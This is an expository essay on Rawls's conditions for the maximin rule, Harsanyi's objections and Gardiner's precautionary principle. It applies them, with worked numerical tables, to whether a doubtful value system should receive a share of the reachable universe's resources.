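# Rawls's Conditions for Maximin and the Sharing-Out of the Cosmic Future

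## The choice to include or exclude a value system, and the maximin rule

The maximin rule is used to choose between options whose outcomes are uncertain. A person who follows it takes the option whose worst possible outcome is better than that of any other option. Game theorists and statisticians use the rule widely. Moral philosophers associate it with John Rawls, the American political philosopher who relied on it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to argue for his principles of a just society. Rawls did not think it a good rule for ordinary life. He considered it reasonable only when one cannot rely on probabilities, gains above the guaranteed minimum matter little, and the other options could have intolerable outcomes. Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on environmental ethics, later applied these conditions to precautionary public policy.

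The usual alternative to maximin is to maximise expected value, which is the sum of an option's possible values, each multiplied by its probability. Under this rule, a terrible outcome counts for little if it is unlikely enough. The two rules pick the same option in many choices, but they can pick different ones when an option carries some chance of disaster. One such choice is whether to give part of the reachable universe's resources to people whose values may turn out to be admirable or abhorrent.

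### What there is to divide

The expansion of space is accelerating, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. Cosmologists call the limit of what it can reach the event horizon. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines this as the distance light can travel from a given moment until the end of the universe, and such a limit exists only if the expansion accelerates. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts it at 16.5 billion light years and calls everything inside it the affectable universe. He counts about 20 billion galaxies there, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. *A Map of the Universe* gives about 2 × 10²¹ as the number of stars that radio signals from Earth will ever pass, which is near the lower end of that range. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, uses a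 figure of roughly 10²² accessible star systems.

These figures are uncertain. Ord estimates that ships travelling at only a tenth of the speed of light would get a tenth as far in every direction, and so reach a thousandth of the matter. He also warns that the limits depend on the standard cosmological model and would need recalculating if the expansion stopped accelerating. But the total matters less than one might expect for deciding who gets what, because the parties are dividing fractions of it.

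There is also no physical need to hurry. About three of the 20 billion reachable galaxies move out of reach each year, so a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of them. A civilisation that could use the time to find out which values deserve resources would have very good reason to wait.

The pressure to decide comes from the possibility that a first division of space could last indefinitely. Forethought argues that it could, because a group that holds a star system may be able to defend it even against a much richer attacker. A target light years away is hard to hit, and defenders could raise clouds of protective dust or threaten to destroy what the attacker wants. The paper describes a second route to permanence, in which artificial general intelligence enforces a constitution that nobody can later undo. Both arguments are conjectures about technology that nobody has built, and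 the one about defence also depends on untested tactics. Physics gives them some support in the very long run. Ord calculates that after about 150 billion years, each gravitationally bound group of galaxies will be cut off from every other, so no group will be able to correct another's mistakes.

### Inclusion and exclusion

Here, a value system is a set of ultimate aims together with holders who would use resources to pursue them. Its share is the fraction of the reachable universe's resources that its holders may use. A value system is included if it is given a share and excluded otherwise.

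Under many divisions, nobody would lose much. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, propose keeping Earth and its surroundings for humans and other existing life, and using the rest of the accessible cosmos for what they call radical optimisation, the rearrangement of matter into whatever has the greatest moral value. Those who want preservation could keep the entire Milky Way and the optimisers would still have almost everything. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a similar bargain, in which people with common-sense ethics build their utopia in our galaxy and total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, take all the other galaxies.

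These bargains work because one side is easily satisfied and neither cares much what the other does far away. If instead both groups want as much as they can get, and each has a very particular idea of what to do with it, Forethought expects that neither will gain much by bargaining compared with keeping its own resources. The problem can be worse for groups that resemble each other. For example, two people who both prize worship but pray to different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

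The problem is different without the second feature. Baum and Owe discuss people who see moral value in natural processes throughout the cosmos, including in lifeless regions. They would see a division that gives the optimisers all but one galaxy as a catastrophe, even though one galaxy is spared. Someone who thinks that a rival's utopia consists largely of suffering will object even more urgently, because suffering is no more acceptable when it takes place ten billion light years away.

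Suppose we must decide whether to give a share to one doubtful value system, D. We could make the mistake of wrongful inclusion, giving D a share when its aims are in fact abhorrent, or of wrongful exclusion, denying it a share when its aims are in fact worth pursuing. Wrongful exclusion is easy to overlook because it leaves no visible victims, even though it means the universe is put to worse use than it might have been.

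### The two rules on one table

A small table with illustrative numbers makes the choice exact. D is either right or abhorrent. Using all reachable resources for the correct aims is worth 1. If D is right, what everyone else does with resources is worth 1% as much as what D's holders would do with them. If D is abhorrent, everyone else's aims are correct, and D's holders do harm equal to *k* times the share of resources they use. The only options are to exclude D or to include it with a 10% share.

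| Option | If D is right | If D is abhorrent | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude D | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Include D at a 10% share | 0.109 | 0.9 − 0.1*k* | The lower of 0.109 and 0.9 − 0.1*k* |

Each entry for inclusion is the sum of the values of D's tenth and the other nine tenths. If D is right, its tenth is worth 0.1 and the other nine tenths are worth 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. If D is abhorrent, the other nine tenths are worth 0.9 and D's tenth subtracts 0.1*k*.

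The maximin rule does not always exclude D, because exclusion also has a bad worst case. If D was right, excluding it wastes nearly the whole value of the universe and leaves only 0.01. Inclusion has the better worst case as long as 0.9 − 0.1*k* is greater than 0.01, which means *k* must be below 8.9. Above 8.9 the rule excludes D. At *k* = 1, where D's use of resources would be as bad as the right use is good, the worst outcome of inclusion is 0.109, so D gets its share. At *k* = 20 the worst outcome of inclusion is −1.1, which is worse than an empty universe, so D gets nothing.

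To use expected value one needs a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, that D is right. Call it *p*. Including D gains 0.099 if D is right and loses 0.1 + 0.1*k* if it is abhorrent, so inclusion has the higher expected value only if

0.099*p* > (0.1 + 0.1*k*)(1 − *p*), or equivalently *p* > (1 + *k*) / (1.99 + *k*).

The credence has to exceed 0.67 at *k* = 1 and 0.955 at *k* = 20. Even a harmless D, with *k* = 0, needs slightly better than even odds, because the resources it wasted could have gone to something good.

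The maximin rule can be either stricter or more permissive than expected value. At *k* = 1, a person who thinks D has a 30% chance of being right will include it under maximin but exclude it under expected value. At *k* = 20, a person who is 97% sure of D will exclude it under maximin but include it under expected value.

The size of the share affects the result under maximin but not under the expected-value comparison. The 10% cancels out of the expected-value comparison because every unit of resources is counted as equally valuable, an assumption one may well dispute. On that assumption, if giving D a tenth is worthwhile, so is giving it half or everything. Under maximin a smaller share is safer. At *k* = 20, D fails the test at 10% but would pass at any share below about 4.7%. If the chooser could pick any share, the best share for D under maximin would be about 33% at *k* = 1 and about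 4.5% at *k* = 20.

Two of the other numbers are doubtful. One is the 1%, which reflects the assumption that the best use of resources is far better than the alternatives. Forethought examines a stronger version, in which the gap is more than a thousandfold, and is agnostic about it. If everyone else's use were worth half as much as D's, the maximin threshold would drop from 8.9 to 4, and the credence needed at *k* = 1 would rise to 0.8. A smaller gap makes exclusion look better under both rules because a mistaken exclusion loses less value.

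The value of 1 for excluding an abhorrent D is also doubtful, because it requires everybody else to use the whole universe perfectly. *Convergence and Compromise* reports William MacAskill's own estimate that a future in which humanity survives would achieve, in expectation, only 5% to 10% of its possible value. Replacing the 1 with 0.1, and scaling the others' part of the inclusion entry to match, makes expected value more lenient, with the credence needed at *k* = 1 falling from 0.67 to 0.53. Maximin becomes much stricter and includes D only if *k* is below 0.8, because the good done elsewhere no longer offsets D's harm.

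The choice depends mostly on *k*, and there is very little evidence about its value. A group that fills its galaxies with temples to a god nobody else believes in has a *k* of about 0 in the eyes of outsiders, because it wastes resources without doing harm. A group that creates suffering has a positive *k*, which might be large. As Forethought points out, many people hold that bads weigh more heavily than goods, and some bads may take fewer resources to produce. A group could also use its share to extract concessions by threatening to create what others most abhor, and on many moral views even a few executed threats would wipe out most of the value of the future.

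One argument makes *k* absurdly large. Forethought considers a view on which goodness has a ceiling, which a pleasant civilisation in one solar system already comes close to reaching, while badness has no floor, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. With 10²² star systems available, the worst possible future would then lie more than 10²² times as far below zero as the best lies above it. Forethought treats this as a problem for such views, because even the slightest chance of the worst future would make human survival a bad bet. The argument also matters for the table, since anyone who accepts this view would consider a *k* of 20 far too low.

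### A common scale for different moralities

The left-hand column of the table values outcomes by D's morality, and the right-hand column by everyone else's. The table puts both on one scale by giving the best use of resources the value 1 in each column, though neither morality requires this.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) state the general problem in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Several philosophers recommend that a person unsure which moral theory is true should score each option by the strength of the reasons each theory gives for it, multiply each score by their credence in that theory, and add the results. This requires comparing scores across theories. Suppose a policy would halve average wellbeing and quadruple the population. Average utilitarians think it wrong to adopt the policy, and total utilitarians think it wrong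 not to. We would then have to determine whether adopting it is more wrong on the first theory than not adopting it is on the second. Some philosophers cited in the article think such questions never have answers, and John Broome thinks they almost never do. If they are right, the expected values above are meaningless. Maximin has the same problem, because someone has to judge whether 0.01 on D's values is better or worse than −1.1 on everybody else's.

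Those who think value systems can be compared have proposed several ways of setting the scale, and Forethought finds no consensus among them. The table uses the one that makes the distance between the best possible outcome and an outcome of zero value the same for every value system. On that convention, *k* depends only on the value system of someone who finds D abhorrent, and is how bad they judge D's use of resources to be compared with how good the right use is.

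A second method equalises the range from best to worst. Take *k* = 20, and suppose that by D's standards nothing is worse than an empty universe, while by the others' standards nothing is worse than D's holders using everything. D's range then runs from 0 to 1, a length of 1, and the others' runs from −20 to 1, a length of 21. Dividing every number in the right-hand column by 21 makes the ranges equal and lowers the harm per unit from 20 to about 0.95. The credence needed to include D falls from 0.955 to just over 0.50, only because the exchange rate between the two scales has changed while the moral conviction has stayed the same. If D's holders had believed in outcomes that were just as bad by their own standards, the two ranges would have matched from the start and *k* would have stayed at 20.

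The third method, equal variance, is the one MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively favour. It equalises how widely each theory's scores spread around their average, on the ground that this gives every theory equal influence. As a rough illustration, suppose there are only three futures, equally weighted: an empty universe, one run entirely by D's holders and one run entirely by the others. At *k* = 20, the rescaled harm is then about 0.97 and the credence needed is about 0.51. A different set of futures would give different figures, which is a weakness when nobody knows the full list of possibilities.

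The result also depends on whether theories are equalised within each decision or across many. Ted Lockhart, who proposed the equal-range rule for moral theories, applied it afresh to each decision. Here there are only two options, so every theory would give one a score of 1 and the other a score of 0, however much was at stake. Then *k* drops out, expected value depends only on whether D is more likely right than not, and maximin ends in a tie, since each option scores 0 on one of the two moralities. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject this version partly because rescaling for each decision can lead a person to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They would fix the scale across all the decisions a person might face, which is an improvement but does not solve every problem. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that variance normalisation, along with several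 other approaches that try to avoid direct comparisons, can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expected moral value according to every theory the person takes seriously.

Unlike expected value, maximin depends on the levels of outcomes and not only on the differences between options. Adding 1 to both entries in the left-hand column would not alter any expected-value threshold, but it would change maximin's verdict. The worst outcome of exclusion would become 1, which inclusion can never match, so the rule would exclude D even when *k* is 0. A chooser who uses maximin therefore has to know where zero lies in each morality, or at least which of two outcomes judged by different standards is worse. People sometimes recommend the rule as the modest choice because it requires no probabilities, but the need to compare levels across moralities makes it less modest than it looks.

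A *k* of 20 on one scale and a *k* of about 1 on another can express the same opinion of D. The thresholds of 8.9, 0.67 and 0.955 hold for the best-to-zero scale and should be reported with it.

### Whose worst outcome

The table uses the single-chooser reading of maximin, in which one chooser, unsure which values are right, asks how badly the whole future could go. On the veil reading, which is closer to Rawls's own use of the rule, many parties each represent a value system without knowing which one, and each asks how badly *that system* could fare under a proposed division. For the single chooser, shutting out an abhorrent D is the best thing that could happen, worth 1 in the table. But for a party behind the veil who may turn out to represent D, it is a total loss, even though everyone else finds D's aims abhorrent.

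## Rawls's three conditions for using maximin

Rawls wanted principles of justice that nobody could have tailored to their own advantage, so he imagined people choosing them without knowing who they were. In this imagined situation, which he called the original position, the parties must agree on principles for the basic institutions of their society from behind a veil of ignorance. Behind the veil, they know general facts about economics and human psychology, but they do not know their class, their talents, their aims in life or what kind of society they live in. Each party tries to do well for itself and takes no interest in how the others fare. But because none of them can tell which principles would favour them, they have to take everyone's good into account.

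In the revised edition of his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) argues that the parties would settle on two principles. One guarantees everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience. The other requires fair equality of opportunity and allows inequalities of income and authority only if they also benefit the worst off. This last requirement is the difference principle. The main rival to these principles is the principle of average utility, under which institutions should maximize average wellbeing.

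Suppose a party had to choose between a society in which two thirds of people have a wellbeing of 10 and the rest have 1, and a society in which everybody has 5. Someone who assumed an equal chance of being anybody would expect 7 from the unequal society, which is its average, and would choose it. Someone following maximin would compare the worst positions, 1 and 5, and choose the equal society. So Rawls has to explain why a party should choose by the worst position and ignore the average.

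He illustrates the maximin rule with three decisions whose results, in hundreds of dollars, depend on circumstances outside the chooser's control:

| | Circumstance A | Circumstance B | Circumstance C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

A person following maximin makes decision 3, which brings in at least $500 whatever happens. If the three circumstances are equally likely, decision 3 also has the highest expected value. But if circumstance A has a probability of only 10% and the other two have 45% each, decision 2 is worth $865 on average and decision 3 only $680. A person following maximin then gives up $185 in expectation to avoid an unlikely loss. Rawls uses the three conditions to identify the unusual situations in which this kind of sacrifice makes sense.

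### The conditions in two versions

Rawls took the conditions from the economist William Fellner's *Probability and Profit* (1965). He restated them in *Justice as Fairness* (2001), a book that grew out of lectures in which he corrected what he had come to see as mistakes in his earlier work. T. M. Scanlon, in his foreword to a reprint of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), calls the revised edition and the 2001 book the definitive statements of Rawls's view. Their wording differs in ways that matter:

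| Subject of the condition | Rawls, revised edition | Rawls, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Probabilities | Knowledge of them is impossible, or at best extremely insecure | The parties have no reliable basis for estimating them |
| 2. Gains above the minimum | The chooser cares very little, if at all, about gains above the minimum that maximin secures | The guaranteeable level is itself quite satisfactory |
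| 3. Worst outcomes of the other options | One can hardly accept them | They are all significantly below the guaranteeable level |

The guaranteeable level is the best of the options' worst outcomes. In the earlier choice about the doubtful value system D, with D's harm *k* set at 20, this level is 0.01, the worst outcome of excluding D.

In the 2001 version, Rawls also explains when each condition would hold fully. The condition on probabilities would hold fully if the concept of probability did not apply at all, the condition on gains if the guaranteeable level were completely satisfactory, and the condition on worst outcomes if those of the other options were far below the guaranteeable level and altogether intolerable.

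The condition on gains changed most. In the revised edition, it requires that the chooser want little beyond the minimum, given what they think makes a life good. In 2001, Rawls still says that it must be rational for the parties not to care much about further gains, but he now takes a quite satisfactory minimum to be enough for that. Either version of the condition can hold without the other. Someone may live comfortably at the minimum and still want far more, and an ascetic may want nothing beyond a minimum that most people would find wretched.

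Rawls can treat the two as equivalent because his parties, in the 2001 book, are trustees for citizens whom the theory regards as free and equal. They must secure what those citizens need and may not risk it for a chance of greater wealth. A person who accepts linear value, on which twice the resources well used are twice as good, could agree that a modest future would be quite satisfactory and still think a larger one worth a serious risk. The 2001 wording seems to fit this case, but the reasoning behind it does not.

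The condition on worst outcomes became comparative. It can now hold to some degree if the worst outcomes of the other options are much worse than the guaranteeable level, and it holds fully only if they are intolerable. But it covers *all* the other options, so it is hard to satisfy when options differ by small steps. If *k* is 20 and the chooser may give D any share, the best share under maximin is about 4.5%, and its worst outcome is about 0.055. A share of 4% has a worst outcome of about 0.050, which is not much worse. Rawls avoids this difficulty because his parties choose from a short list of principles and compare them two at a time.

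The condition on probabilities lost most of its importance over time. In the revised edition, Rawls says that the veil of ignorance excludes all knowledge of likelihoods, and that the parties cannot even list the circumstances they might face. He adds that they must justify their choice to others, especially their descendants, whose rights depend on it. In 2001 he gives the condition a relatively minor role, assumes only that it holds to a significant degree, and says he wants to avoid hard questions about probability.

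Rawls stipulates that well-founded beliefs about probabilities must rest on established facts or well-supported beliefs about the world. He knows this conflicts with the Bayesian view that probabilities can simply be a person's degrees of belief. The parties know their society is prosperous enough to sustain a constitutional democracy, but not whether its people have the political will to do so. Rawls cites Germany between 1870 and 1945, which had the economy and the educated citizens but in his view lacked the will. History contains more aristocracies and dictatorships than democracies, but he doubts that anyone could use this to estimate the odds of democracy in a society they know so little about.

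The two books also differ on how the conditions combine. According to the revised edition, they work best together, and the model case has all three holding to the highest degree. The 2001 book has a more definite rule, under which using maximin is justified if the condition on worst outcomes holds fully, the guaranteeable level is reasonably satisfactory, and the condition on probabilities holds at least in part.

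This rule gives a sufficient but not a necessary condition for using maximin. Rawls says that maximin can be a sensible way to deliberate even when none of the three conditions holds fully, but he does not say how close to holding fully they must be. He also gives no measure of what counts as reasonably satisfactory. So two people can accept his rule and still disagree about whether it applies to a given choice.

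### The argument of 2001

Rawls sets out his argument in four steps:

1. If there are conditions under which it is rational to follow maximin when agreeing on principles of justice, then under those conditions the parties would choose the two principles over average utility.
2. There are such conditions, and in particular the three above.
3. These three conditions hold in the original position.
4. The parties would therefore choose the two principles over average utility.

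The conclusion follows from the first three steps, so a critic has to deny one of them. Step 1 depends on the two principles having the better worst outcome. The corresponding step for D can fail, because in the earlier table exclusion has the better worst outcome only if *k* is above 8.9. Below that figure, a person could accept that all three conditions held and still have no maximin argument for excluding D.

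Rawls thinks step 3 needs the most explanation, and much of his case for it depends on how good the guaranteeable level is. In the revised edition, he says that the two principles secure a satisfactory minimum if they are workable and compatible with reasonable demands of efficiency. He spends much of the book trying to show that they are. In 2001 he defends the claim more directly and admits that he never stated this crucial point expressly in the earlier work. Some readers had taken him to mean a natural level, such as bare survival, below which a person's utility falls towards minus infinity.

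Rawls rejects that interpretation. The guaranteeable level is how well off the least advantaged people are in a society that fully realises the two principles under reasonably favourable conditions. These people have the same liberties as everyone else, fair opportunities and enough income to use both. Rawls also thinks that a constitution which guarantees equal liberties once and for all is the best basis for trust between people with conflicting religious and moral convictions. His safe option is therefore very good, and the argument would be much weaker if people could guarantee themselves only survival.

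To meet the condition on worst outcomes, Rawls must show that the principle of average utility can permit something intolerable. He thinks it is enough that a large majority might sometimes gain more from limiting the political and religious freedoms of a small, weak minority than the minority would lose, so he does not rely on extreme cases like slavery. Utilitarians may doubt that this would ever happen. The economist John Harsanyi, Rawls's best-known utilitarian critic, proposed excluding antisocial preferences, such as malice and the enjoyment of cruelty, from the calculation. Rawls replies that this departs from classical utilitarianism, which counts every pleasure whatever its source, and that Harsanyi must explain why some pleasures should count for nothing. He suspects that the proposal relies on an unstated theory of rights. Harsanyi's restriction also would not rule out every case,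 because a majority can gain from restricting a minority's freedoms without malice.

Rawls also argues from bad outcomes on the ground that the parties are making an agreement. Someone who makes an agreement in good faith must expect to be able to keep it however things turn out, whereas a gambler can plan to recover from a loss. The parties are agreeing to principles permanently, with no second chance, so they should not agree to any that could leave them in a position they would find impossible to accept. Rawls calls this the strains of commitment. A division of space that nobody could later undo would be equally final, although those who had to live with it might never have agreed to it.

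### Harsanyi's two jobs

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, attacked step 2. In the 1950s, before Rawls, he had used a choice much like the original position, but his choosers assumed an equal chance of being anybody and maximised expected utility, so they favoured the society with the highest average utility. He thought Rawls had combined a powerful idea with a bad decision rule.

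His main example is about two jobs. A person who lives in New York can have a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but has to fly to Chicago to take it, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of going is death, so a person following maximin must stay in New York however safe the plane is and however good the Chicago job is. Suppose the person rates death at 0, the New York job at 90 and the Chicago job at 100. Expected utility then favours the flight whenever the chance of a crash is below 10%.

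Harsanyi calls using maximin extremely irrational, because it makes a person's behaviour depend wholly on an unlikely event, no matter how little probability they assign to it. He says that anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

The example refutes maximin as a general rule, but it does not satisfy Rawls's conditions. Death is bad enough to meet the condition on worst outcomes, but accident records give a reliable estimate of the danger, and a tedious, badly paid job is hardly a satisfactory minimum. Under Rawls's rule for combining the conditions, this person has no reason to use maximin. If the New York job were nearly as good as the one in Chicago, and nobody had ever inspected the only available plane, staying in New York would look much more sensible.

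Rawls replies in much the same spirit. He says that he never proposed maximin as a general principle of rational decision, that such a proposal would be simply irrational, and that he and Harsanyi had never disagreed about this. He claims only that maximin is a useful rule of thumb for organising one's thoughts in the very unusual conditions of the original position. Even there the parties do not strictly need it, but it has the advantage of making them consider which of their interests are fundamental.

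This answers the example but not the whole objection. Harsanyi grants that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but he argues that this happens only when the policies it recommends have the highest expected utility, or close to it. When the two rules differ substantially, he thinks maximising expected utility always gives the better answer. If he is right, maximin never does better than expected utility and often does worse.

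Harsanyi also denies that anyone can avoid probabilities by adopting maximin. Suppose you can choose, for free, between a bet that pays $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. If you take the first bet, you are acting as if the candidate's chance of winning is at least one half, whether or not you have thought about it. In the same way, he argues, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly so. Nobody in the original position has reason to be so sure of ending up at the bottom of society.

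Rawls accepts part of this. He says the parties' use of maximin is compatible with maximising expected utility, as long as "utility" means only a formal ranking of how well each option serves their fundamental interests, not pleasure or the satisfaction of desire. Much of the dispute is therefore about what shape the utility function should have.

### A curve with a bend

Critics also complained that Rawls's parties seem irrationally afraid of uncertainty. He answers that they are cautious because they are trustees for people whose particular aims they do not know, and they have to secure those people's liberties before trying to make them richer. But Rawls thanks the philosopher Allan Gibbard for asking whether the parties are then simply utilitarians with an unusually shaped utility function, in which losses below a certain level matter much more than gains above it.

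Rawls draws this function as a curve. The horizontal axis orders possible societies by how well they satisfy the two principles, and the height of the curve shows the utility of belonging to the worst-off group in each society. The curve rises steeply up to the society that fully realises the two principles, then bends sharply and becomes nearly flat. This bend is at the guaranteeable level, and it explains why both the condition on gains and the condition on worst outcomes hold. The first holds because there is little left to gain to the right of the bend, and the second because utility falls steeply to the left.

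Some simple algebra, which is not in Rawls, shows how much work the bend can do. Let the safe option give exactly the guaranteeable level. A risky option has a probability *q* of ending up a distance *L* below that level, and otherwise ends up a distance *H* above it. Each unit lost below the bend costs *s*, and each unit gained above it is worth *t*. The safe option then has the higher expected utility if

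*qsL* > (1 − *q*)*tH*, or equivalently *q* > *tH* / (*sL* + *tH*).

If a possible gain and a possible loss are the same size and the curve is straight, so that *s* equals *t*, the safe option is better only if the chance of loss is above 50%. If the curve is a thousand times steeper below the bend than above it, that threshold falls to about 0.1%. With the same curve but a possible gain a hundred times as large as the possible loss, the threshold rises to about 9%. The safe option is better at every probability of loss above zero only if the curve is completely flat above the bend.

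This makes sense of Rawls's rule for combining the conditions. If the bend is sharp enough, the parties do not need a precise probability to prefer the safe option. They will prefer it as long as they cannot rule out a small chance of disaster, so the condition on probabilities only has to hold in part. It also follows that a person should reject maximin and take the risk if they know that the chance of disaster is below the threshold, or if their possible gains are large enough to raise the threshold above any plausible chance of disaster. Rawls admits in his earlier book that following maximin can become irrational when the possible gains are large enough.

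The same arithmetic weakens Harsanyi's claim about near-certainty. A person with this curve who refuses a 0.2% chance of disaster is acting on a low probability and a very large loss, not as if disaster were nearly certain. Harsanyi's description fits only someone who follows maximin in every choice, however small the danger and however great the gain, and Rawls does not recommend that.

A utilitarian could welcome the curve, because people lose so much when they lose their liberties that parties who aimed to maximise average utility might also choose the two principles. Denying a few people their liberties might occasionally increase total utility. But nobody can measure such totals accurately, and in politics people tend to favour themselves and their own group, so it would be simpler and more practical to protect everyone's liberties from the start.

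Rawls would be pleased if utilitarians accepted his principles on these grounds, but he denies that his theory is utilitarian. He constructed the curve from what citizens need to live as free and equal persons, not from what people actually want. He says any theory of justice can be written as an instruction to maximise a function designed to fit it, so it is trivial that his can be.

He is right, but this limits what the curve can prove. If the curve merely records the judgement that basic liberties come before further gains, it cannot also be evidence for that judgement. Someone who would trade some liberty for enough wealth will draw a straighter curve and see much less reason to use maximin. Rawls concedes that if a defender of average utility denies that some interests are non-negotiable, the discussion is at an impasse for the moment. Anyone who uses the three conditions outside his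 theory has to say where the curve bends and defend that choice.

### The maximin rule and the difference principle

Many readers have taken the difference principle to be the maximin rule applied to society. Harsanyi derives the principle from the rule, arguing that a party who follows maximin must judge every society as if sure to be its worst-off member, and so will judge it by how that member fares. Rawls did much to encourage this reading. In the revised edition, he suggests thinking of the two principles as the maximin solution to the problem of social justice, because a person would choose them if an enemy were to assign that person's place in society. Shenoy and Martin list writings from 1974 and 1978 in which Rawls calls the difference principle a maximin principle. Yet Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, insists that the principle of distribution and the rule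 for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and that his reasons for the principle do not depend on the rule.

The difference between the maximin rule and the difference principle is easiest to see where only one of them applies. Suppose everyone knows exactly how much each person will receive under two tax systems. There is no uncertainty, so the maximin rule reduces to choosing the outcome one prefers, but the difference principle still favours the system that is better for the worst off. Now suppose someone alone on an island finds an unfamiliar mushroom. The maximin rule favours not eating it, because it might be poisonous, and the difference principle is irrelevant because there is nobody to share with.

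Some of Harsanyi's best-known counterexamples are about distribution and do not challenge the maximin rule. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. Harsanyi says that the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, although it would do far more good for the other. Rawls answered in 1974 that the principle does not apply to small-scale decisions like a doctor's. In a postscript, Harsanyi calls this reply singularly inept, since a country dividing its medical budget among hundreds of thousands of patients faces the same choice. He has a point about scale, but the doctor knows what the drug would do for each patient, so the case does not test a rule for choosing when one does not know what will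 happen.

Rawls eventually called his failure to explain the distinction a serious fault in *A Theory of Justice*. He corrected it by splitting his argument into two comparisons. The first is between his two principles and average utility as the only principle of justice. He uses the maximin rule here to defend the equal liberties, and he considers this argument quite conclusive. In the second comparison, both options include the equal liberties and fair opportunity, but one adds the difference principle and the other adds average utility with a social minimum. His argument for the difference principle relies mainly on reciprocity, the idea that those who gain more should do so on terms they can justify to those who gain less. It does not use the maximin rule, and he admits that it is less conclusive.

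The three conditions help to explain why Rawls stops using maximin once both options protect the basic liberties and provide a social minimum. It is then much harder to argue that either option has an intolerable worst outcome, and the risk of such an outcome is the main reason for using the rule.

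## Gardiner's use of the conditions in public policy

Rawls reserved the maximin rule for an imaginary choice, but Gardiner saw a use for it in real ones because governments had already adopted a rule about worst cases, the precautionary principle, without agreeing on what it required. The principle is roughly "better safe than sorry". In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. At the Wingspread conference in 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists went further. They called for precautions against any activity that threatens health or the environment, even before science has fully established cause and effect, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

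### Too weak or too strong

Critics say that the precautionary principle is either trivial or incoherent. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* calls this the dilemma objection. On a weak reading, uncertainty does not excuse inaction in the face of a serious threat. Hardly anyone disagrees with that, so the weak reading settles very little. On a strong reading, we must take precautions against every serious and scientifically plausible hazard. But precautions have hazards too. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent infection also helps resistant bacteria to evolve, so the strong reading both requires and forbids the antibiotics. In the case of D, it would forbid both inclusion, which might supply the resources for enormous suffering, and exclusion, which might waste most of the universe.

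In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), Gardiner restricted the precautionary principle to cases that meet Rawls's conditions on probabilities, gains and worst outcomes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, he added his own requirement that the outcomes considered be realistic in some appropriate sense. He called the result the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle.

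The added requirement is needed because the condition on probabilities does not rule out imaginary disasters. Nobody has a reliable probability for a disaster that someone has just made up, so it would meet that condition more easily than a well-studied one.

The restricted principle avoids the dilemma because it is neither trivial nor so strict that it forbids everything. Where it applies, we must choose the option whose worst outcome is best, even if another option would probably turn out better. If the precaution could itself end in catastrophe, there is no acceptable minimum to fall back on, so the conditions fail and the principle does not apply. The drawback is that people may be left without guidance in the cases where they most want it.

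Gardiner supports the principle with cases in which people already think precaution sensible, such as buying insurance. A householder pays a premium that makes little difference to her life to avoid a ruinous loss. This example fits the conditions on gains and worst outcomes well but the condition on probabilities poorly. Insurers have good statistics on house fires, and their customers would be sensible to insure even after reading them. A sharply bent utility curve like the one Rawls drew explains the purchase without assuming that the probabilities are unknown.

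### Climate change, condition by condition

Gardiner's main example is climate change. In *Ethics and Global Climate Change* (2004), he claims there is a reasonable case that it meets the conditions, and he returns to the argument in *Ethics and climate change* (2010).

Gardiner spends the least time on the condition about worst outcomes. Many of the predicted effects of warming are severe and some are catastrophic, so he thinks some are morally unacceptable.

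The condition on probabilities is harder to assess, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, attaches probabilities to many of its projections. Gardiner points out that most of these probabilities rest on expert judgement and not directly on causal mechanisms. Someone who trusts them will find many of them high enough, and the damage large enough, to justify significant action by ordinary reasoning about risk. The condition holds only for someone who distrusts them and is left with uncertainty, so only that person has a case for acting on *maximin*. The argument also would not work against someone who trusted the probabilities given for the very worst outcomes and thought those probabilities tiny. In 2004, Gardiner thought the probabilities of abrupt changes were unknown.

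For the condition on gains, Gardiner relied in 2004 on a widely endorsed estimate that stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of world production. People arguably care little about such a sum compared with a possible catastrophe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that mitigation would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which is not a negligible sum, and that the condition threatens to confine the principle to trivial cases. Gardiner replied that a large sum can still buy things of little importance. Suppose we could rule out catastrophic climate change and guarantee everyone a decent quality of life, and the only sacrifice was that we accumulated luxury goods two years more slowly. That might satisfy the condition however many dollars the luxuries were worth.

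The figure of two years is plausible if the 2% is right, since a permanent 2% loss in a world economy growing by 3% a year delays every later level of output by about eight months. But Gardiner's example also assumes that the loss falls on luxuries and that nobody drops below a decent life. The 2% average doesn't show who would bear the loss, which could come out of rich people's holidays or poor people's electricity. Gardiner accepts that working out what the condition means would be a substantial project in ethics.

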